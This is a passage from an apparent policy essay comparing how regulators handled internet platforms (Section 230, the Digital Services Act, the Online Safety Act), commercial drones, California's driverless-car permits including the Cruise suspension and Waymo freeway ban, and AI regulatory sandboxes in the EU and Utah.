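Internet platforms are a harder case, because they carry speech and because the harm is much more difficult to count than unpaid loans.

The American rules grew out of two lawsuits. In 1991 a federal court decided that the online service CompuServe was not liable for a defamatory newsletter it carried, since it had not reviewed the contents. Four years later a New York court held that Prodigy, another online service, could be liable as a publisher for a user's accusations against a brokerage because it screened what people posted. Together the decisions gave companies a legal reason not to review what their users wrote.

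Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what others post and protects a service that removes material in good faith. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that a service was immune even when it knew about a defamatory post. The immunity did not extend to federal criminal law or intellectual property law.

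The EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 gave internet platforms less protection. A company that hosts users' material isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, but once it knows, it must act quickly or lose its protection. Governments cannot require it to monitor everything it hosts.

Suppose a customer falsely writes on a review site that a restaurant poisoned her, and the owner complains to the site. In the United States, the site can leave the review up, and the owner can sue only the customer. In the EU, the site risks liability if the complaint makes clear that the review is illegal. The EU rule gives the owner a better remedy, but it also gives the site a reason to delete true reviews whenever a restaurant complains, because deleting them takes less work than investigating.

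Both laws allowed a small company to publish material from millions of strangers without checking it first. Under full publisher's liability, a site that carries ten million posts a day, one in a million of them defamatory, could face ten new lawsuits a day. YouTube, Facebook and Wikipedia would have struggled to start under that rule.

### Tightening after two decades

Congress first narrowed Section 230 in 2018. Backpage, a classified advertising site, had used its immunity under Section 230 to defeat a lawsuit by victims of sex trafficking. The 2018 law, FOSTA, removed that immunity for certain trafficking claims and made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote prostitution. Craigslist closed its personal ads within days of the Senate vote. Federal agents did not need FOSTA to shut Backpage, which they seized shortly before the president signed the law.

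The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 kept the hosting rule from 2000 and added duties that grow with a platform's size. The heaviest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. These platforms must assess the risks from their services every year, reduce those risks, pay for an independent audit and give approved researchers access to data. The threshold depends on how many people a platform reaches, not how dangerous it is, so a vicious forum with a million members falls below it.

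Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 covers services of every size. Companies must assess and reduce the risk from illegal content, and services that children are likely to use have further duties to protect them. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

#### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The European Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act in December 2025, against X, for €120 million. In July 2026 it fined the shopping site AliExpress €550 million for failing to police the sale of unsafe or illegal products (Chávarri, *La Comisión Europea multa con 550 millones a AliExpress*, 2026). It had already fined AliExpress's rival Temu €200 million, and in October it approved Temu's corrective plan (Euronews, *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan*, 2026). In November it issued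 a preliminary finding against TikTok (European Commission, monthly round-up, 2026).

The case against Meta shows how slowly enforcement works. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had appeared on screens in the EU billions of times. Meta had identified the risk, but the risk remained largely unchanged through the company's first four annual assessments. The Commission opened its investigation in April 2024 and announced its preliminary view two years and seven months later, on 3 December 2026. Meta can still contest that view, but if the Commission confirms it, the fine can reach 6% of the company's worldwide turnover.

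In Britain, Ofcom began a programme to enforce age checks on pornography in January 2025 (*Enforcement Programme to protect children from encountering pornographic content*, 2025). In September 2026 it fined one provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for ignoring a request for information (Ofcom, 2026), and the site has since introduced the checks. Later that month Ofcom opened an investigation into Aylo, the company that runs Pornhub. X now reports to Ofcom every quarter on how it deals with suspected hate and terror content that users flag.

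Ofcom's head of online safety, Griffiths (2026), told a House of Lords committee in *Online Safety Act* that recovering fines from overseas sites with no British assets can be particularly difficult. Ofcom can ask a court to block a site or cut off its income, but only while the site is breaking the rules. A site can therefore avoid an order by blocking British users when Ofcom goes to court, then let them back in later. Griffiths suggested that Parliament allow orders against sites that have stopped breaking the rules but could easily start again.

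#### Effects on users

Fines and investigations are evidence that regulators are active. There is much less evidence about whether users are safer, and most of it concerns earlier or narrower laws.

FOSTA's results are discouraging. The US Government Accountability Office, in *Sex Trafficking* (2021), found that prosecutors had used the new criminal provision only once in about three years, partly because older laws had worked well. Sites had also moved abroad, where investigators found it harder to gather evidence.

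Age checks also push some users elsewhere. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang et al., 2025) studied American states that had introduced them for pornography. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by about half, while searches for a large site that did not comply rose by 48%. Searches for virtual private networks, which can disguise a user's location, rose by 24%. These percentages start from different levels, so they don't show how many people stopped watching altogether. They also include searches by adults, although the laws are meant to protect only children.

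A 2017 German law required large social networks to remove plainly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2022) found that posts about refugees became less hateful after the law. Attacks on refugees also fell in towns with many far-right social media users, relative to towns with few. This suggests that a rule can reduce serious harm even when it is introduced more than a decade after the platforms launched.

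### Why the rules came late

By 2018 roughly two-thirds of American adults used Facebook, and many small businesses found their customers there. A strict new rule would have inconvenienced all of them, including people who had never noticed any harm. Dependence on online lending platforms in China was more painful to deal with, because closing an insolvent platform meant telling its savers that their money was gone. One executive told Chen and colleagues that the state remained unwilling to act even after the first defaults. When savers eventually protested, their dependence became a reason for officials to act harshly.

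The power of established companies is a popular but only partly convincing explanation for the delay. Technology companies lobbied hard to keep their protection from lawsuits, but Facebook supported FOSTA in late 2017, and in 2019 Mark Zuckerberg publicly asked governments for new internet rules. Large companies may accept regulation when they can afford to comply and smaller rivals can't. In China the established financial companies were the state-owned banks, which had no obvious reason to defend the platforms.

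The First Amendment also limits how American lawmakers can regulate platforms. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down the Communications Decency Act's main restrictions on indecent material. Section 230 survived, so platforms kept its protection without the restrictions Congress had passed alongside it. Even if Congress repealed Section 230, the First Amendment would still protect much of what platforms publish. In June 2025, however, the Court loosened this limit by upholding a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic sites.

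Disagreement about harm probably mattered more for social media than for lending, where an unpaid loan is easy to recognise. *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in teenagers' well-being, but this small correlation doesn't settle what the technology causes. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times between 2004 and 2006, and found that students' mental health worsened after it arrived. This is stronger evidence of cause, but it was published sixteen years after the period it studied and describes a much simpler Facebook than the one legislators now regulate.

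None of these obstacles fully explains China's delay. Its government faced no strong courts or powerful lending lobby and could close an entire industry once it decided to. It still waited nine years, because it wanted the credit that platforms supplied and did not know how they were supplying it. Timely regulation therefore requires more than removing political obstacles, because someone must also be responsible for examining how the industry operates.

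### Was the delay worth its price?

Supporters of permissionless innovation can argue that waiting was the right choice for the internet. A legislator in 1996 would have written rules for bulletin boards. Strict rules might have prevented services that billions of people now use, and nobody would have known about the loss. On this view, society had to accept the harms of the following two decades to find out what the technology was good for, and governments could still correct the worst of them later.

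This argument is strong against making platforms liable for everything their users post, but weaker against moderate rules, because some were in force all along. Section 230 never covered copyright. Since 1998, American platforms that want protection from copyright claims have had to remove infringing material when the copyright owner notifies them. YouTube grew under that rule while hosting a huge amount of copyrighted video. A similar duty for defamation or threats would have had drawbacks, since people send false complaints to silence their critics, but it probably wouldn't have prevented social media from existing.

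Europe is of limited use as a comparison. It had the stricter liability rule and produced fewer giant platforms, but it also had less venture capital and a market divided by language. American platforms operated successfully in Europe under European law, which suggests that companies that were already large could bear the rule.

The benefits are also hard to measure, because people can depend on a service that they wish did not exist. Bursztyn and colleagues, in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), asked American students how much money they would need to give up TikTok for four weeks. They wanted $59 on average if their fellow students kept using it, but would have paid an average of $28 for everyone, themselves included, to give it up. A government that looked only at the first number would conclude that TikTok was making students better off.

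For Chinese lending, the case for waiting is much weaker. A ban in 2007 would have denied borrowers the credit they gained, but a rule against guarantees in 2012 would have left ordinary peer-to-peer lending legal. Without guarantees, some savers would have stayed away, and the smaller market would have made fewer bad loans but also fewer loans to sound businesses. Anyone defending the delay would have to show that the extra loans to sound businesses were worth more than the losses that the guarantees concealed. Loan records from the failed platforms could help settle this if they separated borrowers who repaid and had no other source of credit from those who borrowed on one platform to repay another.

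For internet platforms, the most useful evidence would come from comparing similar services under different rules at the same time. Researchers could use the Digital Services Act to do this by tracking scams, threats or illegal sales on platforms just above and just below 45 million users, before and after the heavier duties began. If these harms decreased only on the larger platforms, without moving to the smaller ones, and the rules did not drive away useful services, introducing such rules earlier would probably have been worthwhile. However, few platforms are near the threshold and companies count their own users, so the study would need several years of data and a way to check the counts.

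## Conditional licences for drones and driverless cars

Commercial drones in the United States started out close to illegal, whereas websites started with few rules of their own. In 2007 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, announced that nobody could fly a drone for business without its specific approval. An estate agent needed that approval to photograph a roof from a small drone, but a hobbyist could fly the same drone over the same roof without it. Congress told the FAA in 2012 to let drones into the national airspace, and the agency has been relaxing its ban in stages since then. California has licensed driverless cars in stages since 2014, and it has withdrawn some permissions from both companies that ran large robotaxi services there.

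### From a ban to routine flights

The FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations* describes the agency's approach to drones as "phased" and "incremental". Operators had to supply different evidence at each stage.

| Stage | Evidence required | What it opened | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemptions | A petition describing the drone, the pilot and the precautions | Specified work by a named company, within the pilot's sight | First grants in September 2014, 31 months after the 2012 act |
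| Small-drone rule (Part 107) | The pilot's pass in a knowledge test | Daytime flights within sight, by drones under 55 pounds | August 2016 |
| Waivers | An explanation of how the operator would fly safely without a particular limit | Flights at night, over people or beyond sight | From August 2016 |
| Pilot programmes | Flight data from projects run with state, local and tribal governments | Deliveries and inspections at chosen sites | 2017 to 2020, 2020 to 2025, and again from August 2026 |
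| Remote identification | A drone that broadcasts its identity and position | Identification of drones in flight by people on the ground | Published in January 2021, enforced from March 2024 |
| Flight beyond sight (Part 108) | The maker's declaration that the drone meets agreed standards, and a permit or certificate for the operator | Routine long-distance flights | Proposed in August 2025, not final by 3 December 2026 |

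The FAA gave its first exemptions to six film and video companies. Their pilots needed a conventional pilot's certificate, had to keep the drone in sight, and could fly only in daylight over a closed set. Within months the FAA was spending less time on petitions that resembled earlier ones, and it had granted more than 5,500 exemptions by the time Part 107 replaced the process for most operators. So many similar cases were a good sign that a general rule could replace individual decisions.

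Part 107 strictly limits where and how people fly drones, but anyone who stays within those limits needs no further approval. Pilots must generally stay below 400 feet, because most crewed aircraft fly higher except near airports. They must also keep the drone in sight so they can avoid any aircraft that flies lower. The FAA doesn't certify the drone itself. For an ordinary roof inspection, American policy therefore moved most of the way from strict-first to permit-first within about two years of the first exemption.

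An operator who wanted to exceed an operating limit had to apply for a waiver. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2018 that the FAA had rejected 73% of these applications, often because applicants had not supplied enough information. The auditors also found a backlog of requests to fly in controlled airspace, which the FAA later reduced by approving routine requests automatically.

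Night flying is the best example of waivers leading to a better rule. Applicants had to show that other pilots could see their drones in the dark and that their own pilots understood how darkness affects vision. The FAA granted thousands of these waivers, which gave it a record of night flights made under known precautions. In 2021 it let any Part 107 pilot fly at night with suitable lights and training, which were much the same precautions the waivers had required.

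Flight beyond the pilot's sight took much longer. The first pilot programme selected ten state, local and tribal governments from 149 applicants to work with companies on projects such as medical deliveries and pipeline inspections. In 2019 two of the companies, Wing and UPS, became the first drone operators with air carrier certificates. A successor programme, BEYOND, ran until 2025. Daleo (2026), in *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration*, reports that the programme identified further challenges, so a second phase will study flights at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders. The FAA will add up to eight participants, according to AirPro News' *FAA Launches BEYOND Phase 2 To Expand Drone Integration* (2026).

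A government can keep running trials without deciding what result would be good enough, and auditors found some of this problem in the drone programmes. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office criticised the FAA for lacking a complete strategy for integrating drones. In 2025 the inspector general credited the agency with progress on flights beyond the operator's sight, but found that it could do more to analyse the data it collected.

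Before remote identification, a police officer who saw a drone over a stadium couldn't tell who was flying it. Drones that need registration must now broadcast an identifier, their position and the position of the pilot or launch site. But the Government Accountability Office found in 2024 that many police forces knew little about using these signals.

### The rule for flight beyond sight

Badgi (2026), in *Beyond Line of Sight*, expects Part 108 to help most with emergency response, infrastructure inspection and logistics. The FAA's proposal would work in stages. A delivery company with up to 100 active drones could operate under a permit, much as restricted authorisation lets a British financial start-up trade on a small scale. A company with a larger fleet would need a certificate and be supervised more closely.

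The main dispute is over whether drones or crewed aircraft should give way. Pilots are supposed to look out for other aircraft, but a delivery drone has no pilot on board to do this. The drone can easily avoid an aircraft that broadcasts its position, but many small private planes don't. The FAA therefore proposed that crewed aircraft that don't broadcast should yield to drones in some circumstances, though not near airports, in the busiest airspace or over the most crowded areas. This would make delivery drones cheaper because they would need less equipment to detect aircraft, but private pilots would have to avoid small machines that are very hard to see.

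The FAA reopened public comments on this question in January 2026, and the Government Accountability Office later found gaps in its plans for preventing collisions between drones and crewed aircraft. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Congress had wanted a proposal by September 2024 and that the FAA published it eleven months late. The final rule is due on 7 December 2026. The White House office that reviews regulations received it on 10 July and still had it on 3 December.

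### How safe the drones were

The FAA receives more than 100 reports a month of drones near airports, but these are poor evidence about commercial operators because pilots can mistake a bird or a balloon for a drone and usually can't tell who is flying a real one. Confirmed collisions are rare. In 2017 a drone hit an Army helicopter near New York, and in January 2025 another made a hole in the wing of a plane fighting the Los Angeles fires. Neither man was flying commercially, and both had let their drones go out of sight.

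These cases suggest that the FAA was strictest with the wrong group. The 2012 act barred it from making new rules for most model aircraft until Congress lifted the ban in 2018. But commercial pilots under Part 107 don't have to report how many flights they make, so nobody can compare their accident rate with the hobbyists'.

Licensed operators have hurt people too. In December 2024 several drones fell during a holiday light show in Orlando, and one badly injured a seven-year-old boy. The FAA suspended the waiver that had let Sky Elements, the company that ran the show, use one pilot to fly many drones at once.

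### What the wait cost

Zipline, a Californian company, began delivering blood by drone in Rwanda in October 2016, when most American companies could not yet fly a drone beyond a pilot's sight. Its drones flew themselves to rural hospitals and dropped packages by parachute. Apart from a small emergency project in North Carolina in 2020, Zipline waited until September 2023 for the FAA's permission to make commercial deliveries beyond a pilot's sight without observers on the ground.

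Rwanda benefited greatly from adopting drone delivery early. *Effect of unmanned aerial vehicle (drone) delivery on blood product delivery time and wastage in Rwanda* (Nisingizwe et al., 2022) examined 12,733 orders delivered between 2017 and 2019. Deliveries took about 50 minutes on average, 79 minutes less than the estimated drive and 98 minutes less than past road deliveries. Hospitals also threw away less blood, because they could order it when they needed it instead of storing it until it expired. A year after deliveries began, 67% fewer units expired than the earlier trend predicted. The study did not measure how many patients survived because of the drones.

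The United States lost less than this for each year it waited, because many American hospitals keep blood on site and can be reached by good roads. The FAA also handles around 45,000 flights a day and must account for thousands of private planes, whereas Rwanda has one busy airport. A drone company that could fly safely over rural Rwanda in 2016 might not have been ready to fly over New Jersey.

Rwanda also licensed drones conditionally, but it did so quickly. Its government contracted with one company, Zipline, for one task, and Zipline coordinated its flights with air traffic controllers. In 2018 the country adopted rules under which an operator explains how it will meet a safety target for a particular mission. The fair criticism of the FAA is therefore that it was slow to license individual companies in places with few aircraft and long drives, such as rural Alaska. Licensing them sooner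 would have given it better evidence for Part 108 several years earlier, and it could have kept the general ban on flights beyond the pilot's sight in the meantime.

### California's three permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing a self-driving car with a safety driver, testing it with nobody at the wheel, and deploying it for public use. Rules for the first permit took effect in September 2014. PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018) reports that the state began accepting applications for the other two in April 2018, and that 50 companies were then testing with a driver.

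Few companies reach the last stage, deployment. In March 2025, the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025) listed 30 companies testing with a driver, six testing without one, and three with deployment permits. The permits differed in scope. WeRide could test empty cars in San Jose and Santa Clara only by day, and Mercedes-Benz could deploy its system on certain highways at up to 40 miles per hour. Waymo could operate at any hour, at any speed and in all weather across much of the Bay Area and Los Angeles.

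A robotaxi company needs further permission from the California Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. The DMV and the commission have overlapping authority, as San Francisco's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) points out, and they don't always agree. In August 2023 the commission let Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, charge for rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. The city had asked it to impose safety requirements first. Within days a Cruise car collided with a fire engine that had its siren and lights on, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, as InsideEVs reported.

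### The suspension of Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour before it stopped again.

Cruise met DMV officials the next day. According to the California DMV's suspension order (2023), the video officials saw ended at the first stop, and nobody from Cruise told them the car had moved again. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits.

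Cruise later published the findings of a law firm it had hired to investigate. Cruise acknowledged that more than 100 employees, including some who gave the briefings, had known about the dragging before the meetings with officials. The company said it had intended to play the whole video and let officials ask questions. Fortune (2024) reported that connection problems sometimes interrupted the video, and that the law firm criticised Cruise's "passive, nontransparent approach". Stanford CIS (2024), a centre for internet law, noted that the firm could not interview some staff, in some cases because Cruise had laid them off.

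Cruise had to send the federal road safety regulator a written description of events before, during and after the crash, but the description left out the dragging. A bad connection can't explain that omission. Cruise gave the regulator the full video the same day but did not correct the written account in its next report, ten days after the accident. In 2024 the company admitted to providing a false record and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if the company met certain conditions for three years.

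The suspension was a much heavier penalty than the fine. It had no end date, and under the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), Cruise had to satisfy the department before its driverless cars could return. This reversed the default, because the cars would now stay off the road unless the DMV acted. Requesting a hearing would not have paused the order, and the police could impound any car operated in violation of it. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so it could still gather evidence that it had fixed the problem.

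Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country two days after the suspension and later cut about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis. GM blamed growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, according to ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis*. KQED's *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis* linked the decision to the collision and the suspension. Both explanations are plausible, since a company falls further behind its competitors while it can't carry passengers.

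The system's main weakness was its dependence on Cruise for information. Cruise's cars kept operating in San Francisco for 22 days after the accident, and for half of that time the DMV did not have the full video. If the other agency had not mentioned the dragging, the delay might have been much longer.

### The permit system in 2026

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. Companies must now complete the three stages in order, and an ordinary car must cover 50,000 miles in each of the two testing stages, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe. The safety case must cover at least 14 areas, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*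 (2026).

The required mileage can expose a clumsy car but provides almost no evidence about its death rate. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for American drivers. If a self-driving car had the same rate, the chance of no deaths in *n* miles would be e^(−*rn*), where *r* is the rate per mile. This chance falls to 5% at about 275 million miles, so a company would need to drive that far without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars are no deadlier than human drivers. By the same formula, a car ten times as deadly as a human driver would have a 99% chance of completing 100,000 miles of testing without a death.

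Most of the evidence about rare accidents therefore has to come after deployment. Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week. Assuming five miles per ride, its cars would drive 275 million miles in a little over two years. The new rules require companies to report collisions, system failures, hard braking and stuck cars, along with miles driven. This lets the DMV calculate rates that the FAA can't calculate for small drones. Since July, police have also been able to issue notices when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* reports that repeated or severe violations can lead to suspension.

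The DMV also gained explicit power to limit a company's fleet size and where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive. It still has a lot of discretion, because it can revoke a permit if a car poses an "unreasonable risk", a term that Covington notes the rules don't define. This lets the department act on a danger that nobody anticipated, but makes it hard for a company to predict when it will lose its permit.

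#### Waymo's freeway ban

In August 2026 California's utilities commission allowed Waymo to expand in the Bay Area and Los Angeles and to enter Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). Three months later the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state.

California's DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", and has given no date for lifting the ban. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May after its cars drove into closed construction zones. It told the federal regulator in June about more than a dozen such incidents, updated its software and resumed freeway rides in late July. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed section of Highway 101. The next day another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing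 traffic, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

The DMV acted within six days of a near miss on Highway 101 that involved no collision or injury, whereas with Cruise it had taken 22 days to act on a serious injury. Waymo can continue on ordinary streets but must prove that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before they return to freeways, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The November incidents show that the first round of corrections had not worked, although Waymo had considered them good enough to resume service.

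Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Even if that is exactly right, a good average can hide a particular weakness, and this one endangers road workers much more than passengers. The claim is a better argument against suspending the whole service than against a partial ban, because a full suspension would put many passengers in cars with human drivers. A partial ban lets the DMV deal with the weakness while keeping most of the benefit.

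The new rules also opened California to self-driving trucks, which must complete 500,000 miles in each testing stage. Popa (2026) reported in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that Aurora and Kodiak received the first testing permits in August. Days earlier, the Teamsters union had sued the DMV over the rules, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*.

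### Why regulators could take permission back

Some people want to license frontier AI, so it is worth knowing which features of cars and drones made these licences workable.

Regulators could count the vehicles they had licensed. When they asked Cruise to halve its fleet, the request was clear and anyone could check whether the company had complied. Numerical limits also let a regulator expand permission gradually, as the FAA proposes to do with its 100-drone permits. Drones were harder to count when many belonged to anonymous hobbyists, which is partly why the FAA introduced registration and remote identification.

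Failures were also easy to see. When a car drags a pedestrian, it happens on a public street, in front of witnesses and cameras, and several agencies investigate. Cruise could delay the DMV's discovery of what happened but had little chance of preventing it. A driver's video of the Waymo car and the police spread widely online before the DMV announced its ban.

The DMV could make its decision effective immediately. Cruise had a known owner, a depot and several hundred large white cars, so it could not have kept operating in secret. But the DMV's authority applies only in California. Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets voluntarily, and a company that cared less about its reputation could have continued them in Arizona.

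Each accident injured only a few people, in one place. Regulators could therefore wait for evidence from real streets, because a fault would usually cause one crash, rather than thousands, before they learned of it. This limit on harm is less secure than it looks, because a company's cars share much of their software. The DMV relied on this overlap when it suspended Cruise's test cars over an accident involving a deployed one. Waymo's cars have stopped at intersections during a power cut (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). A faulty update could also cause many cars to make the same mistake on the same day. The new rules require a fresh permit decision for seven kinds of change to a service, and they let local emergency officials order every driverless car out of an area. Companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes.

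## Sandboxes for AI in Europe, Britain and the United States

Article 57 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires every member state to set up an AI sandbox or join another country's, though companies can choose whether to take part. Britain's medicines regulator and the state of Utah have run smaller schemes since 2024, and a bill introduced in the US Senate would let companies apply through the White House for relief from federal rules. The usual candidates for sandboxes are products that a regulator can examine one at a time, such as hiring software and medical devices.

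### Article 57 of the AI Act

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including software that screens job applicants or controls a safety feature of a lift. Before selling one, a company must show that the system meets requirements on data, accuracy, documentation and human oversight. A sandbox lets the company work out how to do this with a regulator's help.

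Any company that is developing or plans to develop an AI system can apply to join a sandbox. *Chapter VI*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines a sandbox as a framework in which companies can "develop, train, validate and test" an innovative system for a limited time under supervision. The European Commission must set common rules on who qualifies. Its draft rules let small companies join for free and allow authorities to recover their costs from larger ones, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*.

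Suppose a company in Madrid has built software that ranks job applicants. It agrees with the Spanish authority on a sandbox plan that sets out the test's aims, conditions, timetable and methods. The authority then supervises the test, helps look for risks and explains what the Act requires. If the software ranks applicants over 50 below equally qualified younger ones, the company has to reduce that risk. If it can't, the authority can suspend the test or remove the company from the sandbox.

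As long as the company keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, no authority may fine it for breaching the AI Act. Protection from fines under other laws is narrower. The company is safe from data protection fines, for example, only if the data protection authority helped supervise the test and gave guidance. Participants also remain liable for damage to third parties, so an applicant whom the software wrongly rejected can still sue.

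At the end, the company receives an exit report on what it did and what the test found. The amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* requires the bodies that check whether a product complies to take this report "positively into account" and to speed up their work to a reasonable extent. Exit reports therefore carry some legal weight, unlike admission to the FCA's sandbox. Giving them that weight is reasonable if they describe failures as candidly as successes.

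Regulators may learn less from exit reports than companies do. The Commission can read an exit report only if the company agrees, and the report can be published only if both the company and the authority agree. A company with an embarrassing result can therefore keep the details from most other regulators. National authorities must publish annual reports, or summaries of them, that cover incidents and lessons, but a summary of a dozen tests may not contain enough detail to judge a single product.

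### Testing on real people

A sandbox test can take place in real conditions under terms that the company and the authority agree on. Article 60 of the EU AI Act also lets companies test high-risk systems on real people outside a sandbox. The company must register the test and send a plan to the national authority. According to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.60*, the company can treat the plan as approved if the authority doesn't reply within thirty days, unless national law requires express permission. An overloaded authority could therefore permit a test without reading the plan.

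Other conditions make up for some of this. A test can last six months and be extended once, by up to six more. The people involved must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time, except in some police uses where asking for consent would defeat the test. The company must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions, a condition that puts into law Collingridge's advice to prefer reversible choices. In the Madrid example, the employer could throw out the ranking and read the applications again.

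In July 2026 the EU introduced Article 60a, which lets member states permit real-world tests of AI in products such as cars, aircraft and machinery. It keeps the time limit, the consent rules and most of the other safeguards in Article 60, but omits the requirement that the system's decisions be reversible. National rules for these tests must still ensure a high level of protection for health and safety. The EU probably left out the reversibility requirement because nobody can undo a car's swerve. The requirement works well for software that gives advice, because a person can ignore the advice, but it would rule out many tests of machines that act.

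### The new deadline and the number of sandboxes

Member states originally had until 2 August 2026 to get their sandboxes running. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days before that deadline and gave them another year. It also postponed the duties that the sandboxes are supposed to help companies meet.

| What must happen | Original date | Current date |
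|---|---|---|
| National sandboxes operate | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Duties begin for high-risk uses such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties begin for high-risk AI in products such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The new dates slightly improve the timing. Under the old timetable, a hiring-software company might have gained access to a sandbox only on the day its duties began. It should now have access at least four months before they begin, though a six-month test that started on the deadline for opening sandboxes would still finish two months after the duties took effect. The delay also gives companies less reason to enter early, because protection from fines matters little before the duties apply.

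Few countries were close to meeting the original deadline. In August 2025, only Spain had a working sandbox, according to a count by the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern cited in *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026). Five countries were building one, four had said they would, and sixteen had announced nothing; the count leaves one country out. Spain's sandbox began with 12 high-risk systems, and in December 2025 the Spanish authority drew on that experience to publish guidance on complying with the Act.

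Countries also had to design their sandboxes without knowing the common rules. The Commission published a draft of them in December 2025, and the EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2026), was still commenting on it the following March. Marcelin warns that national authorities may have very different resources and companies might choose the least demanding sandbox.

*Testbed Europe* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) describes the AI Act as a space for "perpetual experimentation and regulatory learning". The amendment partly fits this description, since lawmakers changed the timetable after seeing how the first parts of the Act had worked. But the delay was mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and had little to do with new evidence about how AI systems behave.

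#### The Council's recommendation of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Council of the EU announced that member states had agreed on common principles for regulatory sandboxes of every kind. The principles allow temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). Under the principles, governments should set clear conditions on eligibility, liability and how a product reaches the market after a test. They should also have procedures for stopping experiments that fail or could cause harm, and make it easier to run tests across borders.

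The Commission's proposed recommendation changes little for AI. It is not binding, and Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU law, reports that it is aimed at areas that EU legislation does not yet cover. Article 57 of the AI Act already covers AI sandboxes. *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) describes the proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up, which goes beyond administrative coordination. For AI, the most useful part may be the call for joint guidance on collecting results and evaluating sandboxes, because the British financial sandbox ran for years without good comparisons.

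### Utah's agreements with companies

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. A company whose product might conflict with a state rule can ask the office for a "regulatory mitigation" agreement, which lasts up to a year and can be extended once. An agreement can reduce fines, give the company time to correct a violation before the state penalises it, or require the company to compensate users.

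One of Utah's first agreements was with ElizaChat, which was developing a wellbeing app for teenagers. A chatbot's conversations with a teenager about depression might count as unlicensed therapy. The state left the licensing law in place but promised ElizaChat a chance to correct any violation before facing a penalty, and the company accepted safeguards in return.

The office also consulted therapists, companies and researchers about mental health chatbots, and in March 2025 the state passed a law regulating these chatbots. They must disclose to users that they are not human. Suppliers may not sell users' health information and face limits on advertising to them. A supplier that writes, files and follows a safety policy gains a legal defence if the state accuses its chatbot of practising without a licence. The law passed within months of the ElizaChat agreement, so it was probably based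 more on the consultation than on test results. Even so, Utah turned what its office had learned into rules for every supplier, including those that never applied for an agreement.

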